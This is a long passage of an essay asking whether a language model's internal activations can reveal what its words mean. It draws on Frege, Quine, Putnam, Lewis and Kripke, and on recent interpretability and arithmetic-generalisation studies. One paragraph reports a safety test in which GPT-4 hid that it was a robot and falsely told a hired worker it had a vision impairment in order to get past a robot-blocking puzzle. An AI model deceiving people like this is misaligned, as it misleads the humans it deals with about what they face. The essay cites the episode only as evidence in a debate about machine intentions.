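# Whether a model's internal representations reveal what its expressions mean

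## What reading a meaning from an internal state involves

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. They often report that some internal state of a language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, "represents" a concept, a fact or an intention. In doing so, they go beyond measuring the state and interpret it as being about something. It is an open question whether anyone can work out what the numbers inside a model are about, and from that what the model's words mean. Philosophers of language were arguing over the same question about humans long before there were language models.

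### Four meanings of one shout

*The Singleton Fallacy* (Sahlgren and Carlsson, 2021) describes a woman who walks up to a closed door with a stack of boxes in her arms, looks at the person standing next to it and calls out "Door!" What the word means here, and where one would look to find out, depends on which of at least four things "the meaning" refers to.

An expression's meaning may be its reference, which is the thing, kind or property in the world that the expression picks out. Here the reference is the door in front of her, and one finds it by looking at the building.

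The meaning may be the sense, which is the way an expression presents what it refers to. The German logician Gottlob Frege drew this distinction in 1892 to explain how someone can learn something from hearing that Hesperus is Phosphorus, when both names refer to Venus. The door in our case might also be the fire exit, and a person could know that the door is shut without knowing that the fire exit is. Looking at the building will not settle the sense, because the sense depends on how the woman is thinking of the thing.

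The intended meaning is what she means to convey on this occasion, presumably that the other person should open the door. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, use a similar example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" and means that a co-worker should bring him the slab. No dictionary entry for "door" includes a request, so the evidence for one has to come from the boxes, where she is looking and what she does next.

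Finally, the meaning may be an inferential role, the pattern of inferences and associations that connects an expression with others. For "door", these include that doors open and shut, that a locked door needs a key, and that somebody with both arms full cannot easily turn a handle. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which follows the philosopher Robert Brandom, describes this role as the commitments and entitlements that come with an expression and what follows from it. Charting the role would require following the word through many sentences, because a single shout adds very little.

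A listener can get one of these right and another wrong. Sahlgren and Carlsson imagine a bystander who answers "yes, it is" and points at the door. This bystander understands the reference but misses the request. Another misreads what the woman literally asked for but sees what she needs, and takes the boxes out of her arms. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, borrow a related distinction from the philosopher Diego Marconi. Inferential competence is skill with relations between words, as in paraphrase and definition, and referential competence is the ability to connect words with things. Someone who had only ever read about doors might have good inferential competence and still fail to pick a door out of a row of objects. So anyone who claims to have found an expression's meaning inside a model has to say which of the four they found.

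### From an expression to activations

Suppose someone gives a language model a story containing the scene with the boxes and asks it to continue. Most current models use a design called the transformer. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. In an example from Millière and Buckner, GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", which are not the parts a linguist would choose. Each token then receives a long list of numbers, called its embedding. At this point, a given token has the same embedding in every text, regardless of who is speaking or why.

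The lists now pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part weighs the other tokens available to each position and brings in information from them, so that the numbers at "Door" can pick up something from "boxes" a sentence earlier. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the list at each position separately. Both parts add their result to what was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this out in equations. If h stands for the lists at all positions as they enter a layer, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

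h′ = h + Attention(h)

h (leaving the layer) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer adds its output to the lists of numbers it receives, so the lists at any depth equal the original embeddings plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step converts the list at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program draws a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

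An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one piece of input. No engineer chose what the numbers stand for. Training starts with random settings and adjusts them over many steps so that the token that came next in the training text becomes more probable.

Attention brings in information from the surrounding words, so a word's activation depends on its context. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, gives the example of "play", which a transformer represents differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play". Likewise, "Door!" from a woman with boxes and "Door!" from a pupil in a vocabulary test start from the same embedding but end up with different activations. This is a reason to examine the activations, since they vary with the situation, at least as far as the text describes it, and so does intended meaning.

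A raw activation is hard to interpret directly, so researchers look for parts of it that they can interpret. Early work examined single neurons, each of which supplies one number, but many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers now more often look for directions. A direction is a fixed list of numbers as long as the activation itself. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a total that measures how far the activation points in that direction. A feature is a direction, or another learned component of activations, that researchers treat as one unit and usually label. Usage of the term varies. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, the entries of a learned dictionary and the nodes of a circuit as things called features.

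Barez and colleagues hold that a feature belongs to a concept only if its strength predicts where the concept is present and changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in ways connected with that concept. They caution that even a feature that meets this fairly demanding standard may not be the model's only way of encoding the concept. For example, researchers have found a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also encode refusal in other structures. Barez and colleagues also allow that a network may use concepts with no natural description in human terms. An English label on a feature for such a concept would be an approximation at best.

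Leading models no longer learn from text alone, and many also learn from images. Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers use its scores to train the first model further. Cheng and Cotterell point out that this feedback adds a signal about successful communication that plain text does not contain.

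### What anyone observes

The bystander at the door and the researcher with the activations both infer meanings rather than observe them. The bystander hears a word, sees the boxes and infers a request. A neuroscientist could add measurements of the woman's brain, but would still have to infer something from them. For the model, the evidence is its output, its activations, and the facts about how people trained it and use it. The claim under examination is that people in general infer meanings from behaviour, inner states and surroundings, whether they are interpreting each other or machines.

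By itself, the claim is not very sceptical. Doctors infer infections from fevers and blood counts, and are often right to be sure. Those who think internal states can reveal meaning need only an inference good enough to rely on. The disagreement starts over what, if anything, prevents such an inference.

The mildest view is that reading meanings is difficult in practice. On this view, there is an answer and there is evidence that would show it, but the evidence is hard to gather and the tools are crude, so better tools would help. For example, refusal may depend on many layers and components of a model, in which case a researcher who has found one direction has not found the rest.

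A stronger view is that the evidence fits several meanings, although one of them may be right. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, see this problem in sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to break an activation into a few active features from a large set. The method does not yield a unique set of features, so the choice among them stays open. They find the same kind of problem in neuroscience. Researchers can decode what category of object a person is seeing from recordings across much of the human visual system, yet only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it. Successful decoding therefore does not show whether the brain uses the information at that location. Hu and colleagues think researchers can reduce this uncertainty by removing or changing the information and observing the effects downstream. It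 is harder to say whether any evidence would be enough to single out one meaning.

The most radical view is indeterminacy, which holds that there is no fact about what an expression means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend this view for the text models write in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a speaker's intentions determine which of its possible meanings a sentence has on a given occasion, and that language models have no such intentions. In their example, a person who says "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" has one of the two women in mind as the wearer. If a model produces the same text, they conclude, nothing makes either reading the right one. The philosophers Quine, Putnam and Kripke raised problems of underdetermination and indeterminacy about human speakers decades earlier.

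Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise, that models lack the intentions, is the easier one to challenge. Millière and Buckner share the worry about ambiguous sentences and doubt that models have stable intentions, but they allow that models may have something similar. In a safety test, GPT-4 had to get past a puzzle designed to keep out robots, and it asked a hired worker for help. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal this, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The episode is only an anecdote, as Millière and Buckner say. Still, if a model can have states that work like intentions, there may be a fact about who is wearing the red glasses, and whether the model has such states depends partly on what happens inside it. Defending the no-fact view therefore requires some interpretability research.

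Evidence for one of these views is not necessarily evidence for the next. A tool's failure on new text suggests practical difficulty but provides very little evidence about whether there was a fact to find. One can also consistently hold different views about different kinds of meaning, for example that a word's inferential role in a model is merely laborious to chart, that activations underdetermine its reference, and that the model has no intended meaning at all.

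### The octopus and the robot doorman

The current argument takes its terms from Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that it can evoke. If someone shouts "Door!", e is the shout and i is the wish to have the door opened. Understanding means recovering i from e. Expressions also have a conventional meaning, which stays constant across contexts. A listener first works out the conventional meaning, then uses the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind to infer the intent.

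They use a thought experiment to argue that form alone does not teach this relation. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

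The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to write that after similar messages. The reply satisfies A only because she supplies the meaning herself. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it cannot connect "bear" or "stick" with anything. Bender and Koller think more eavesdropping would not help, because people keep saying new things about a changing world.

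Bender and Koller also considered the reply that a network's internal representations might themselves be meanings. They granted that these representations capture similarity between words, which they called a weak reflection of meaning, but denied that they are conventional meanings or intents. Part of this follows from the definition. If meaning is a relation between expressions and something else, neither a list of numbers nor a pattern of brain activity can be a meaning. The definition leaves open whether an internal state could stand in the right relation to things outside it. Bender and Koller also accepted that a system might learn some meaning from text combined with other data, such as photographs. Their argument was about training on form only, so it does not directly apply to today's leading models.

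Sahlgren and Carlsson object to the definition itself. They use the term "singleton fallacy" for the mistake of treating meaning and understanding each as a single thing. They distinguish structural understanding, shown by producing coherent language, from referential understanding, shown by identifying things, and social understanding, shown by grasping intentions. They suggest there may also be a performative kind, shown by carrying out an action. They argue that using intents as the test would lead to the absurd conclusion that a scripted chatbot that books restaurant tables and sorts callers' replies into a few intent categories understands more than a model with near-human reading comprehension.

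They also doubt that intents are definite enough to go into a formula, since it is unclear whether an intent belongs to a word, a sentence or a whole turn, which could be as long as a novel. Speakers are not always the best judges of their intents either, as when someone has to say "I did not mean it like that". This matters for reading intents from activations. If the woman with the boxes wanted help but had not settled on what kind, a search for the exact intent behind "Door!" may be a search for something more precise than she had in mind.

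They imagine the octopus tapping a transatlantic internet cable for twenty years. They agree that it still could not recognise a bear, but think it might well have something reasonable to write about sticks. A system can learn from people's words whatever effect meanings have on which words they choose.

In their own thought experiment, Sahlgren and Carlsson imagine a robot doorman with a language model trained on text and images. Someone carrying heavy boxes approaches and shouts "door!" The robot uses the sight of the boxes to classify the shout as a request for help, and opens the door. Sahlgren and Carlsson think it would be strange to deny that the robot understood, and that for most practical purposes the question of "real" understanding is redundant.

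The doorman example makes a good case for *saying* that a machine understood. It makes a weaker case about what the machine's inner states mean, because the designers supplied the list of intents, including the label "request for assistance". If behaviour settles whether a machine understood, there is little reason to look inside it. Millière and Buckner give a reason to look, using a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. This machine holds a conversation as well as any adult by looking up answers that a large team wrote in advance. Most philosophers deny that it is intelligent, because of how it works inside.

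In a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers who answered agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* also reports computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's view that this is an empirical question, which people should settle by studying what models represent. *Asymmetric Communication* rejects the premise of that approach. It locates meaning in the public practices by which people use expressions and hold one another to them. On that view, even a complete account of a model's activations would not reveal what its expressions mean.

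## Why the same evidence fits more than one meaning

### Quine's rabbits

In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine asked how a linguist could translate a language that no outsider had ever learned, a task he called radical translation. A rabbit runs past, a local speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test it, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes whether the speaker agrees.

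Even recognising agreement takes some guessing, because gestures differ between cultures. Quine's linguist hears the answers "Evet" and "Yok" and repeats the speaker's own statements back to him. If the speaker usually answers "Evet", it probably means yes. The linguist can then work out what Quine called the stimulus meaning of "Gavagai", which is the set of sensory stimulations that would prompt the speaker to agree, paired with the set that would prompt him to disagree. Quine defined it by stimulations rather than rabbits because a good fake rabbit would prompt the same answer as a real one.

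Suppose the stimulus meanings of "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" match perfectly. Quine was content to treat the two as equivalent when each is a one-word sentence, roughly "there's a rabbit". But as a term, "gavagai" might refer to rabbits, to rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life), or to undetached rabbit parts, such as a leg still on the rabbit. Whenever one of these is in view, so are the others. Pointing does not settle which one is meant, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of it and at some of its parts.

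The linguist could point at the rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A yes rules out "rabbit part" only if the local expression used in the question means "is the same as". If it means "belongs to the same rabbit as", a speaker who was talking about parts would also say yes. A translator can keep any of the readings of "gavagai" by adjusting the translation of other words. Quine thought that no further evidence would decide between the readings, and that there was no fact about which one was correct. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, there is never one uniquely correct way to determine what a speaker means and believes.

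Quine deliberately left out evidence from inside the speaker's head. He wrote that looking deep into it would be "inappropriate even if feasible", because he was after the usage that a community teaches its members, and brains differ in their wiring. He still held this view in 1987, when he argued that linguists have no choice but to be behaviourists, since people learn a language by observing what others say and having their own attempts corrected (quoted in *Gavagai and TZQQA*, a post on the blog Language Log). Interpretability researchers have no reason to accept this restriction. A record of the speaker's brain might show, for example, that the speaker tracks whole animals and never keeps count of their parts. Quine's argument therefore does not show that internal evidence would be useless.

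The philosopher Gareth Evans objected in 1975 that the rival readings fail even on Quine's own evidence, once we look at how words combine. If "gavagai" refers to undetached rabbit parts, then the white foot of a brown rabbit is a white gavagai, and speakers who see it should agree to "white gavagai". Presumably they would not. Translating their word for "white" as "part of something white" doesn't help, because the foot is part of something white, namely itself. To get the right answers, the translator would have to read "white" as "part of a white rabbit" next to "gavagai" and as something else next to "foot". *Gavagai again* (Williams 2008) lists Evans and Jerry Fodor among those who offered counterexamples to Quine, and Crispin Wright among those who suggested patches.

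Evans's point works well against reading "gavagai" as "rabbit part". It answers underdetermination by showing that the evidence is richer than it first seemed and fits one reading better than another. But it relies on the rabbit having many parts, some of which differ from the whole in colour. Quine also had a more general method that doesn't depend on parts. It uses a proxy function, a rule that gives every object a stand-in, with no two objects sharing one. *Ontological relativity II* (2019), a lecture handout on Quine, uses the rule that pairs each object with the whole world minus that object. "Harry" then refers to everything except Harry, and "is tall" is true of the world minus a tall thing. "Harry is tall" is still true, as is every other true sentence about Harry. "White gavagai" is still false of the brown rabbit, because the world minus that rabbit is not the world minus a white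 thing.

### A language with three names

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam developed this kind of reinterpretation into an argument about reference in general. A language with three names, "Venus", "Earth" and "Mars", and one predicate, "has a moon", is enough to show how it works. On the usual reading, each name refers to the planet with that name, and the predicate is true of Earth and Mars. A predicate's extension is the set of things it is true of, so the extension of "has a moon" is {Earth, Mars}.

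We can now shift every name one planet outwards and send the last one back to the start, so that "Venus" refers to Earth, "Earth" refers to Mars and "Mars" refers to Venus. If we also shift the extension of "has a moon" in the same way, it changes from Earth and Mars to Mars and Venus.

| Sentence | Usual reading | Shifted reading | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Venus has a moon" | Is Venus in {Earth, Mars}? No | Is Earth in {Mars, Venus}? No | False |
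| "Earth has a moon" | Is Earth in {Earth, Mars}? Yes | Is Mars in {Mars, Venus}? Yes | True |
| "Mars has a moon" | Is Mars in {Earth, Mars}? Yes | Is Venus in {Mars, Venus}? Yes | True |

This has nothing to do with planets. Write r(n) for the thing that a name n refers to, E for the predicate's extension, and π for any permutation, which is a rule that rearranges the objects without merging any two. The new reading gives

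r′(n) = π(r(n)) and E′ = {π(x) : x is in E}

Since π never sends two objects to the same place, π(r(n)) is in E′ exactly when r(n) is in E, so each simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" also keep theirs, because their truth depends only on the truth values of their parts. "Something has a moon" remains true and "everything has a moon" remains false, because both extensions have two members and leave one planet out. For a predicate that relates two things, such as "is larger than", we apply π to both members of each pair. Three objects can be arranged in six ways, so the usual reading has five alternatives, and with ten objects it has more than three and a half million.

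The shifted reading can still match the ordinary one when the world changes, if the shifted predicate is stated as a rule that makes it true of a planet whenever the planet before it in the circle has a moon. Suppose Venus captured a passing asteroid as a moon. "Venus has a moon" would become true on the ordinary reading. On the shifted reading, "Venus" refers to Earth, whose own moon is unchanged, but the predicate would become true of Earth because Venus comes before it in the circle. The sentence would therefore become true on both readings. In 1981 Putnam gave an example in which "A cat is on a mat" is reinterpreted so that "cat" refers to cherries in the actual situation, yet the sentence is true in exactly the same possible situations as before. The permutation also preserves every relation among the expressions, so anyone who hopes to read reference from the pattern of relations alone,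 for example by matching the representation spaces of two models, has to say what excludes the shifted reading.

### What could rule out the shifted reading

The philosopher Donald Davidson worked on a related problem about people. Suppose a man looks at a window and calls it a door. He may use "door" to mean window, or he may use the word as we do and have mistaken the window for a door. We could work out what he means if we knew what he believes, or the reverse, but at the start we know neither. Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) concludes that an interpreter has to work out both at once, from evidence available to someone who does not understand the language.

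To make this possible, Davidson relied on a principle of charity. The interpreter looks for a theory that makes the speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", all by the interpreter's own standards. If the man calls every window a door and never tries to walk through one, a charitable interpreter will favour the view that "door" is his word for windows. This is a good answer to the underdetermination Davidson had in mind, where the same words can be explained by either a strange meaning or a strange belief. But it doesn't rule out the permutation, because the shifted reading makes the speaker right whenever the usual reading does, so the two are equally charitable as far as the truth of his sentences goes.

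Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, quoted Davidson's principle and posed the problem more generally. He supposed that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the masses and charges of his particles, his history, the light and sound that reach him, and how he would behave in other circumstances. The task is to use these facts to "solve for the rest", which means Karl's beliefs and desires, both as we would express them and as he would, and the meanings of his sentences. Lewis was asking what makes these attitudes and meanings what they are ("how do the facts determine these facts?"), not how someone could find them out in practice.

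Lewis proposed six constraints on a solution. Karl should mostly believe and desire what we would in his place, which allows for the mistakes we would have made with his evidence. His beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what his body does. He should take part in a convention of using sentences truthfully, which involves expectations about what his conversation partners will do. A finite and reasonably simple set of rules should give his sentences their meanings. His beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, and they should be the same whether we express them in his language or ours. Lewis later decided, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), that he had stated the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only one of his kind.

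Karl is fictional, but researchers who have a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are in a position close to that of his interpreter. They can record every activation and rerun the model on any input they like, which no neuroscientist can do with a person. They may still lack parts of P, because Lewis included the subject's history and surroundings, and the training data for many models is not public. Lewis also assumed that two Karls who were physically alike in every respect could not differ in what they meant. On that assumption, complete evidence would leave no underdetermination. If two interpretations still fit all the physical facts and all the constraints equally well, nothing else could make one of them right, so the meaning is indeterminate between them.

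Putnam thought that only our own interpretation could tie words to things. In a series of works that began with *Realism and Reason*, he concluded that an ideal theory, one that passes every test we could ever set, could not turn out to be false, because some way of assigning references would always make it true.

In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) traced this to the assumption that our descriptions alone determine what our words refer to. A detective who says "Jack the Ripper did this, that and the other" introduces a new name for whoever fits the description. This works because the words in the description already refer to things. If we introduce our whole vocabulary at once, as referring to whatever would make our total theory true, no word refers to anything yet, and almost any world will supply suitable references in countless ways. Lewis concluded that something other than our descriptions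 must constrain reference.

Suppose someone proposes a causal constraint on reference, so that "Venus" refers to Venus because Venus, and not Earth, leads people to use the name. Putnam replies that this is just more theory. The words "cause" and "refer" belong to our language too, so a permutation can reinterpret them along with the rest. Lewis answers that a reading has to conform to the constraint itself. If causes do fix reference, a reading that ignores them is wrong even if it makes our sentence about causes come out true. This seems right, and it removes Putnam's reason for thinking that no constraint could help, but it doesn't establish which constraint fixes reference. Lewis was confident that there is one because he took it as obvious that our words refer to fairly definite things, and someone who doubts that will find little here to change their mind.

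Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, proposed that facts about the things referred to help settle what an expression refers to. He argued that some properties are more natural than others because they mark real similarities and differences in the world, and that natural properties and the things they mark out are better candidates for reference. He compared a cat named Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind Bruce. The density and chemistry of the matter change sharply at Bruce's boundary but not at the chunk's. The same consideration would favour rabbits over arbitrary slices of rabbits.

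In its simplest version, the proposal allows a set to be a predicate's extension only if its members are exactly the things in the domain that share some natural property. In the three-planet language, this doesn't rule out the shifted extension {Mars, Venus}, because Mars and Venus both have atmospheres made mostly of carbon dioxide and Earth does not. It doesn't rule out the names' shifted referents either, because Earth is as natural a thing to refer to as Venus. The proposal is more useful for larger languages, because a single permutation would have to map the extensions of dozens of predicates to natural groupings at the same time, and it is hard to see how it could.

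If Lewis is right, this answers indeterminacy and not just underdetermination, because naturalness is part of what makes a reading correct rather than just evidence that it is. The answer would also apply to a language model's words, provided that they refer to anything, because it does not depend on the speaker's psychology. But it requires a rather strong claim about the world. Van Fraassen (1997), in a paper also called *Putnam's Paradox*, describes it as the view that classes are real and divide into arbitrary and natural ones. There is also some dispute over how large a role Lewis meant naturalness to play. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* treats the popular summary, that meaning is use plus naturalness, as a fallible rule of thumb rather than his theory.

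### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein presents a problem that does not depend on limiting the evidence to behaviour. Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and someone now asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

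All your earlier sums agree with both plus and quus. If you meant quus, the answer that fits your past meaning is 5. What fact about you makes it true that you meant plus?

Kripke's sceptic lets you cite any fact, including everything that has ever gone on in your mind, to show which function you meant by "plus". Remembering a rule you gave yourself, such as to count out two heaps of marbles and then count them all together, doesn't settle the question, because you have only applied "count" to a limited number of heaps. You may have meant "quount", which agrees with counting until a heap has 57 marbles in it. A mental image doesn't settle it either, because you would also need a rule for applying the image to new cases. Nor does a special feeling that goes with adding, because the feeling doesn't determine that the answer to 68 + 57 should be 125. The sceptic concludes that even an observer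 who could see your whole mind could not tell which function you meant.

Kripke argues that we can't answer the sceptic by pointing out that plus is a much simpler hypothesis. Simplicity can help with underdetermination, where we must choose between two hypotheses about what is the case. The sceptic instead claims indeterminacy, that there is no fact for the hypotheses to be about, and a reason to prefer one of them does not supply that fact. Lewis's naturalness can do more, because he would say that being more natural itself makes a function a better candidate for what you meant.

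Another reply appeals to your dispositions, or what you would do in various circumstances. It says you meant plus because you would have answered 125 if anyone had asked you earlier. Kripke raised two difficulties. First, your dispositions are finite, but addition also covers numbers too long for you to take in before you die. Second, you are disposed to make mistakes. If you regularly forget to carry when you are tired, the function that exactly fits your dispositions is not addition, and your slips are correct answers on that function. To discount them, we would have to say which answers are slips, and that depends on which function you meant. Dispositions are still good evidence about how you will answer the next case, so they help with underdetermination, but it is much less clear that they make one answer correct.

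Kripke, writing on Wittgenstein's behalf, answers the sceptic by appealing to the community. Other people mark 5 as wrong, and we say that someone means plus when their answers stand up to this kind of correction over time. This does not supply the missing fact about the individual, and the sceptic could ask the same question about the whole community, which has corrected only a finite number of sums. Kripke accepts that nothing in the individual's mind settles what they mean, and explains why it still makes sense to talk about meaning. If he is right, no tool for reading activations, however good, would find a fact that makes an answer correct.

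### A network with two weights

Kripke's argument is easier to assess for a machine simple enough to understand completely. Take a network with a single unit, which multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

output = w₁x + w₂y

Suppose training on pairs of numbers below 57 leaves both of a network's weights at exactly 1. The training examples fit plus and quus equally well, but from the weights we can work out, without trying the case, that the network will output 125 for 68 and 57. Quus is therefore wrong as a prediction of what the network will do.

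Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, makes a similar point with a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers may fit two rules equally well, one about pointed and floppy ears and one about slitted and round pupils. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would distinguish the two rules. But Budding thinks that a rule that merely matches the answers does not explain them. An explanation requires finding a structure inside the network that corresponds to the rule and causes the answers. Budding, following the philosopher Martin Davies, calls this tacit knowledge.

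The two weights still allow more than one interpretation. Suppose the program stores each number in eight bits, so it can only represent the numbers from 0 to 255 and starts again at 0 after 255. The network now returns 44 for 200 and 100. We could say that the network adds and the storage causes an error, or that the network correctly performs arithmetic that wraps round at 256, as a clock does at 12. Both descriptions predict every output. Most people would choose between them based on what the engineer wanted the network for, which is a fact about the engineer rather than the network.

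The weights also do not determine what the numbers stand for. Suppose an input or output of n stands for 2 to the power n. The inputs 3 and 4 then stand for 8 and 16, and the output 7 stands for 128, which is 8 times 16. On this reading, the network multiplies, with the same weights and activations. Slide rules worked on this principle. As in Putnam's permutation, every change in what the inputs stand for comes with a matching change in the operation. But here neither reading is strange, so naturalness gives little reason to choose between adding and multiplying. The choice would ordinarily depend on how people connect the inputs and outputs to other things, for instance whether they enter lengths directly or convert them to logarithms first.

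### The challenge to meaning as use

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, October 2026) applies Kripke's argument to language models. It challenges the idea that the pattern of an expression's use fixes its meaning. Barman and colleagues think language models put a powerful version of this idea into practice, because the models learn words from the contexts in which they occur. Training data, however large, is always finite, so it fits more than one rule, just as your past sums do. Barman and colleagues argue that a good score on new examples doesn't show that a model has learned the general rule either, because the new examples only make the finite list longer.

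Several small models were each trained on 50,000 addition problems and then tested on longer numbers. Lucie-7B, trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, got 98.6% of sums right within that range, 13.6% with one or two extra digits, and 2.3% with three or four. When the models were given more help with the structure of numbers, the sharp drop in accuracy came at longer numbers, but it still occurred. Qwen3-0.6B, trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, improved from 0% to 34% on numbers three or four digits longer when it was explicitly told which digits line up in the same column.

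In one of the models, Llama-3.2-1B, a probe (a small classifier trained on the activations) could recover the last digit of the sum only 12.7% of the time after ordinary training, which is close to chance. Extra training on numerical structure raised this to 84.8%, but the model still got almost none of the sums right at three or four digits beyond its training range. So a model's activations can contain information about the answer even when the model has no reliable procedure for adding longer numbers.

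Barman and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they say that the plus and quus problem predicts this collapse. Kripke's sceptic makes no prediction about what anyone will answer, and the challenge applies just as much to a person or a calculator that gets every sum right. The collapse is ordinary evidence, obtainable by testing, that these models do not compute addition for long numbers. It shows that their performance on short numbers did not determine how they would behave on long ones. We cannot tell from the scores whether Lucie-7B was adding badly or doing something else correctly. Lewis would count the naturalness of addition in favour of the first description and its poor fit with the model's answers against it, but he gave no general way to weigh the two.

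Barman and colleagues also consider several replies to the sceptic. One is that training gives a model something like a disposition, a set of probabilities that applies to new cases. They answer that nothing guarantees that new cases follow the same distribution as the old ones. Another reply comes from the theory of learning in the limit. A learner can start by assuming that a universal claim is true and give it up on meeting a counterexample, so it needs to change its mind at most once. Barman and colleagues respond that this assumes the words in the claim keep the same meaning as the examples accumulate, which is what the sceptic disputes.

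They propose testing two abilities separately from whether a model gets answers right. Abstraction means replacing particular values with variables to form a general function, and recursion means applying a fixed procedure repeatedly to its own results. In one problem, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to produce the formula (a − b − c)d and then use its own formula on a problem with the same structure about a laboratory that makes ceramic blanks. On 214 such pairs, Qwen3-32B scored 91.6% and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 90.2% when they solved the second problem directly. When the models had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%. With much larger numbers in the problems, these scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%.

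To test recursion, the researchers gave the models an explicit rule for adding digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it carried out the written steps correctly in only 24 of those. With 35-digit numbers, it got 39 right. The models tested are all open ones from 2024 and 2025, far behind the leading models of late 2026, so these results are weak evidence of how well AI can now do arithmetic. The gap between 90 and 24 is still a reason to be careful about inferring a procedure from correct answers.

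These tests distinguish between hypotheses about a model better than a single accuracy score does, so they reduce underdetermination. But they cannot answer Kripke's sceptic. If a model wrote out every step correctly for 35 digits, it would have produced a longer but still finite list of behaviour, and the sceptic could reinterpret the rule for each step just as before. Barman and colleagues suggest that an account based purely on use is missing abstraction and recursion, but they leave putting this idea into practice to future work.

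They see one important difference between models and people. Other speakers keep correcting a person, while a model under test faces only a benchmark, which they describe as a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases. But models also get some correction outside benchmarks. Users complain about wrong answers, people rank outputs, and developers use the rankings for further training. If communal correction is enough for a person to mean plus, then a model corrected this way for years might mean plus too, although the correction comes in batches and mostly reaches the next version of the model.

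## What makes an internal state about something

Suppose researchers find a pattern of activation in a language model that appears whenever a text concerns water. It appears for rivers and rain, for a thirsty traveller with an empty flask, and for the French word "eau". The researchers label it "water". That label is a claim about what the pattern represents, but their recordings show only when it appears.

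*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) distinguishes two things that researchers often conflate under the word "feature". The vehicle is the internal item that does the representing, here the activation pattern. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as cats. Researchers can find a vehicle by inspecting the network, but to identify its content they also need a theory of content, which explains what makes a vehicle represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

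Nobody has a complete theory of what makes an internal state about something. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) finds two sorts of principle in most existing theories. Information principles make a state's content depend on its causes, and use principles make it depend on its effects. Chalmers thinks it is not obvious whether a complete theory is possible, but he expects at least partial theories, limited to certain systems or kinds of state.

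### What brings the pattern about

The simplest information principle is that a state represents whatever it correlates with under suitable conditions. Neuroscientists use a similar principle when they conclude that a neuron represents edges at a certain angle because it fires when such edges are in view. For the water pattern, the evidence would be recordings of the model's activity as it processes thousands of texts, some about water and some not.

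Correlation alone doesn't settle what the pattern is about, because the pattern correlates with several things at once. These include texts about water, a family of words, and, more loosely, water itself. A report on a drought would activate it, though a drought involves very little water. Correlation also leaves no room for mistakes. Suppose the pattern also appears for a story about a glass of clear gin. It then correlates better with "water or gin" than with "water", and if "water or gin" is its content, we can't say that the model mistook gin for water, even though we would like to. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding therefore adds the requirement that misrepresentation be possible. Chalmers regards this as a test that any good theory must pass, not as something that itself determines content.

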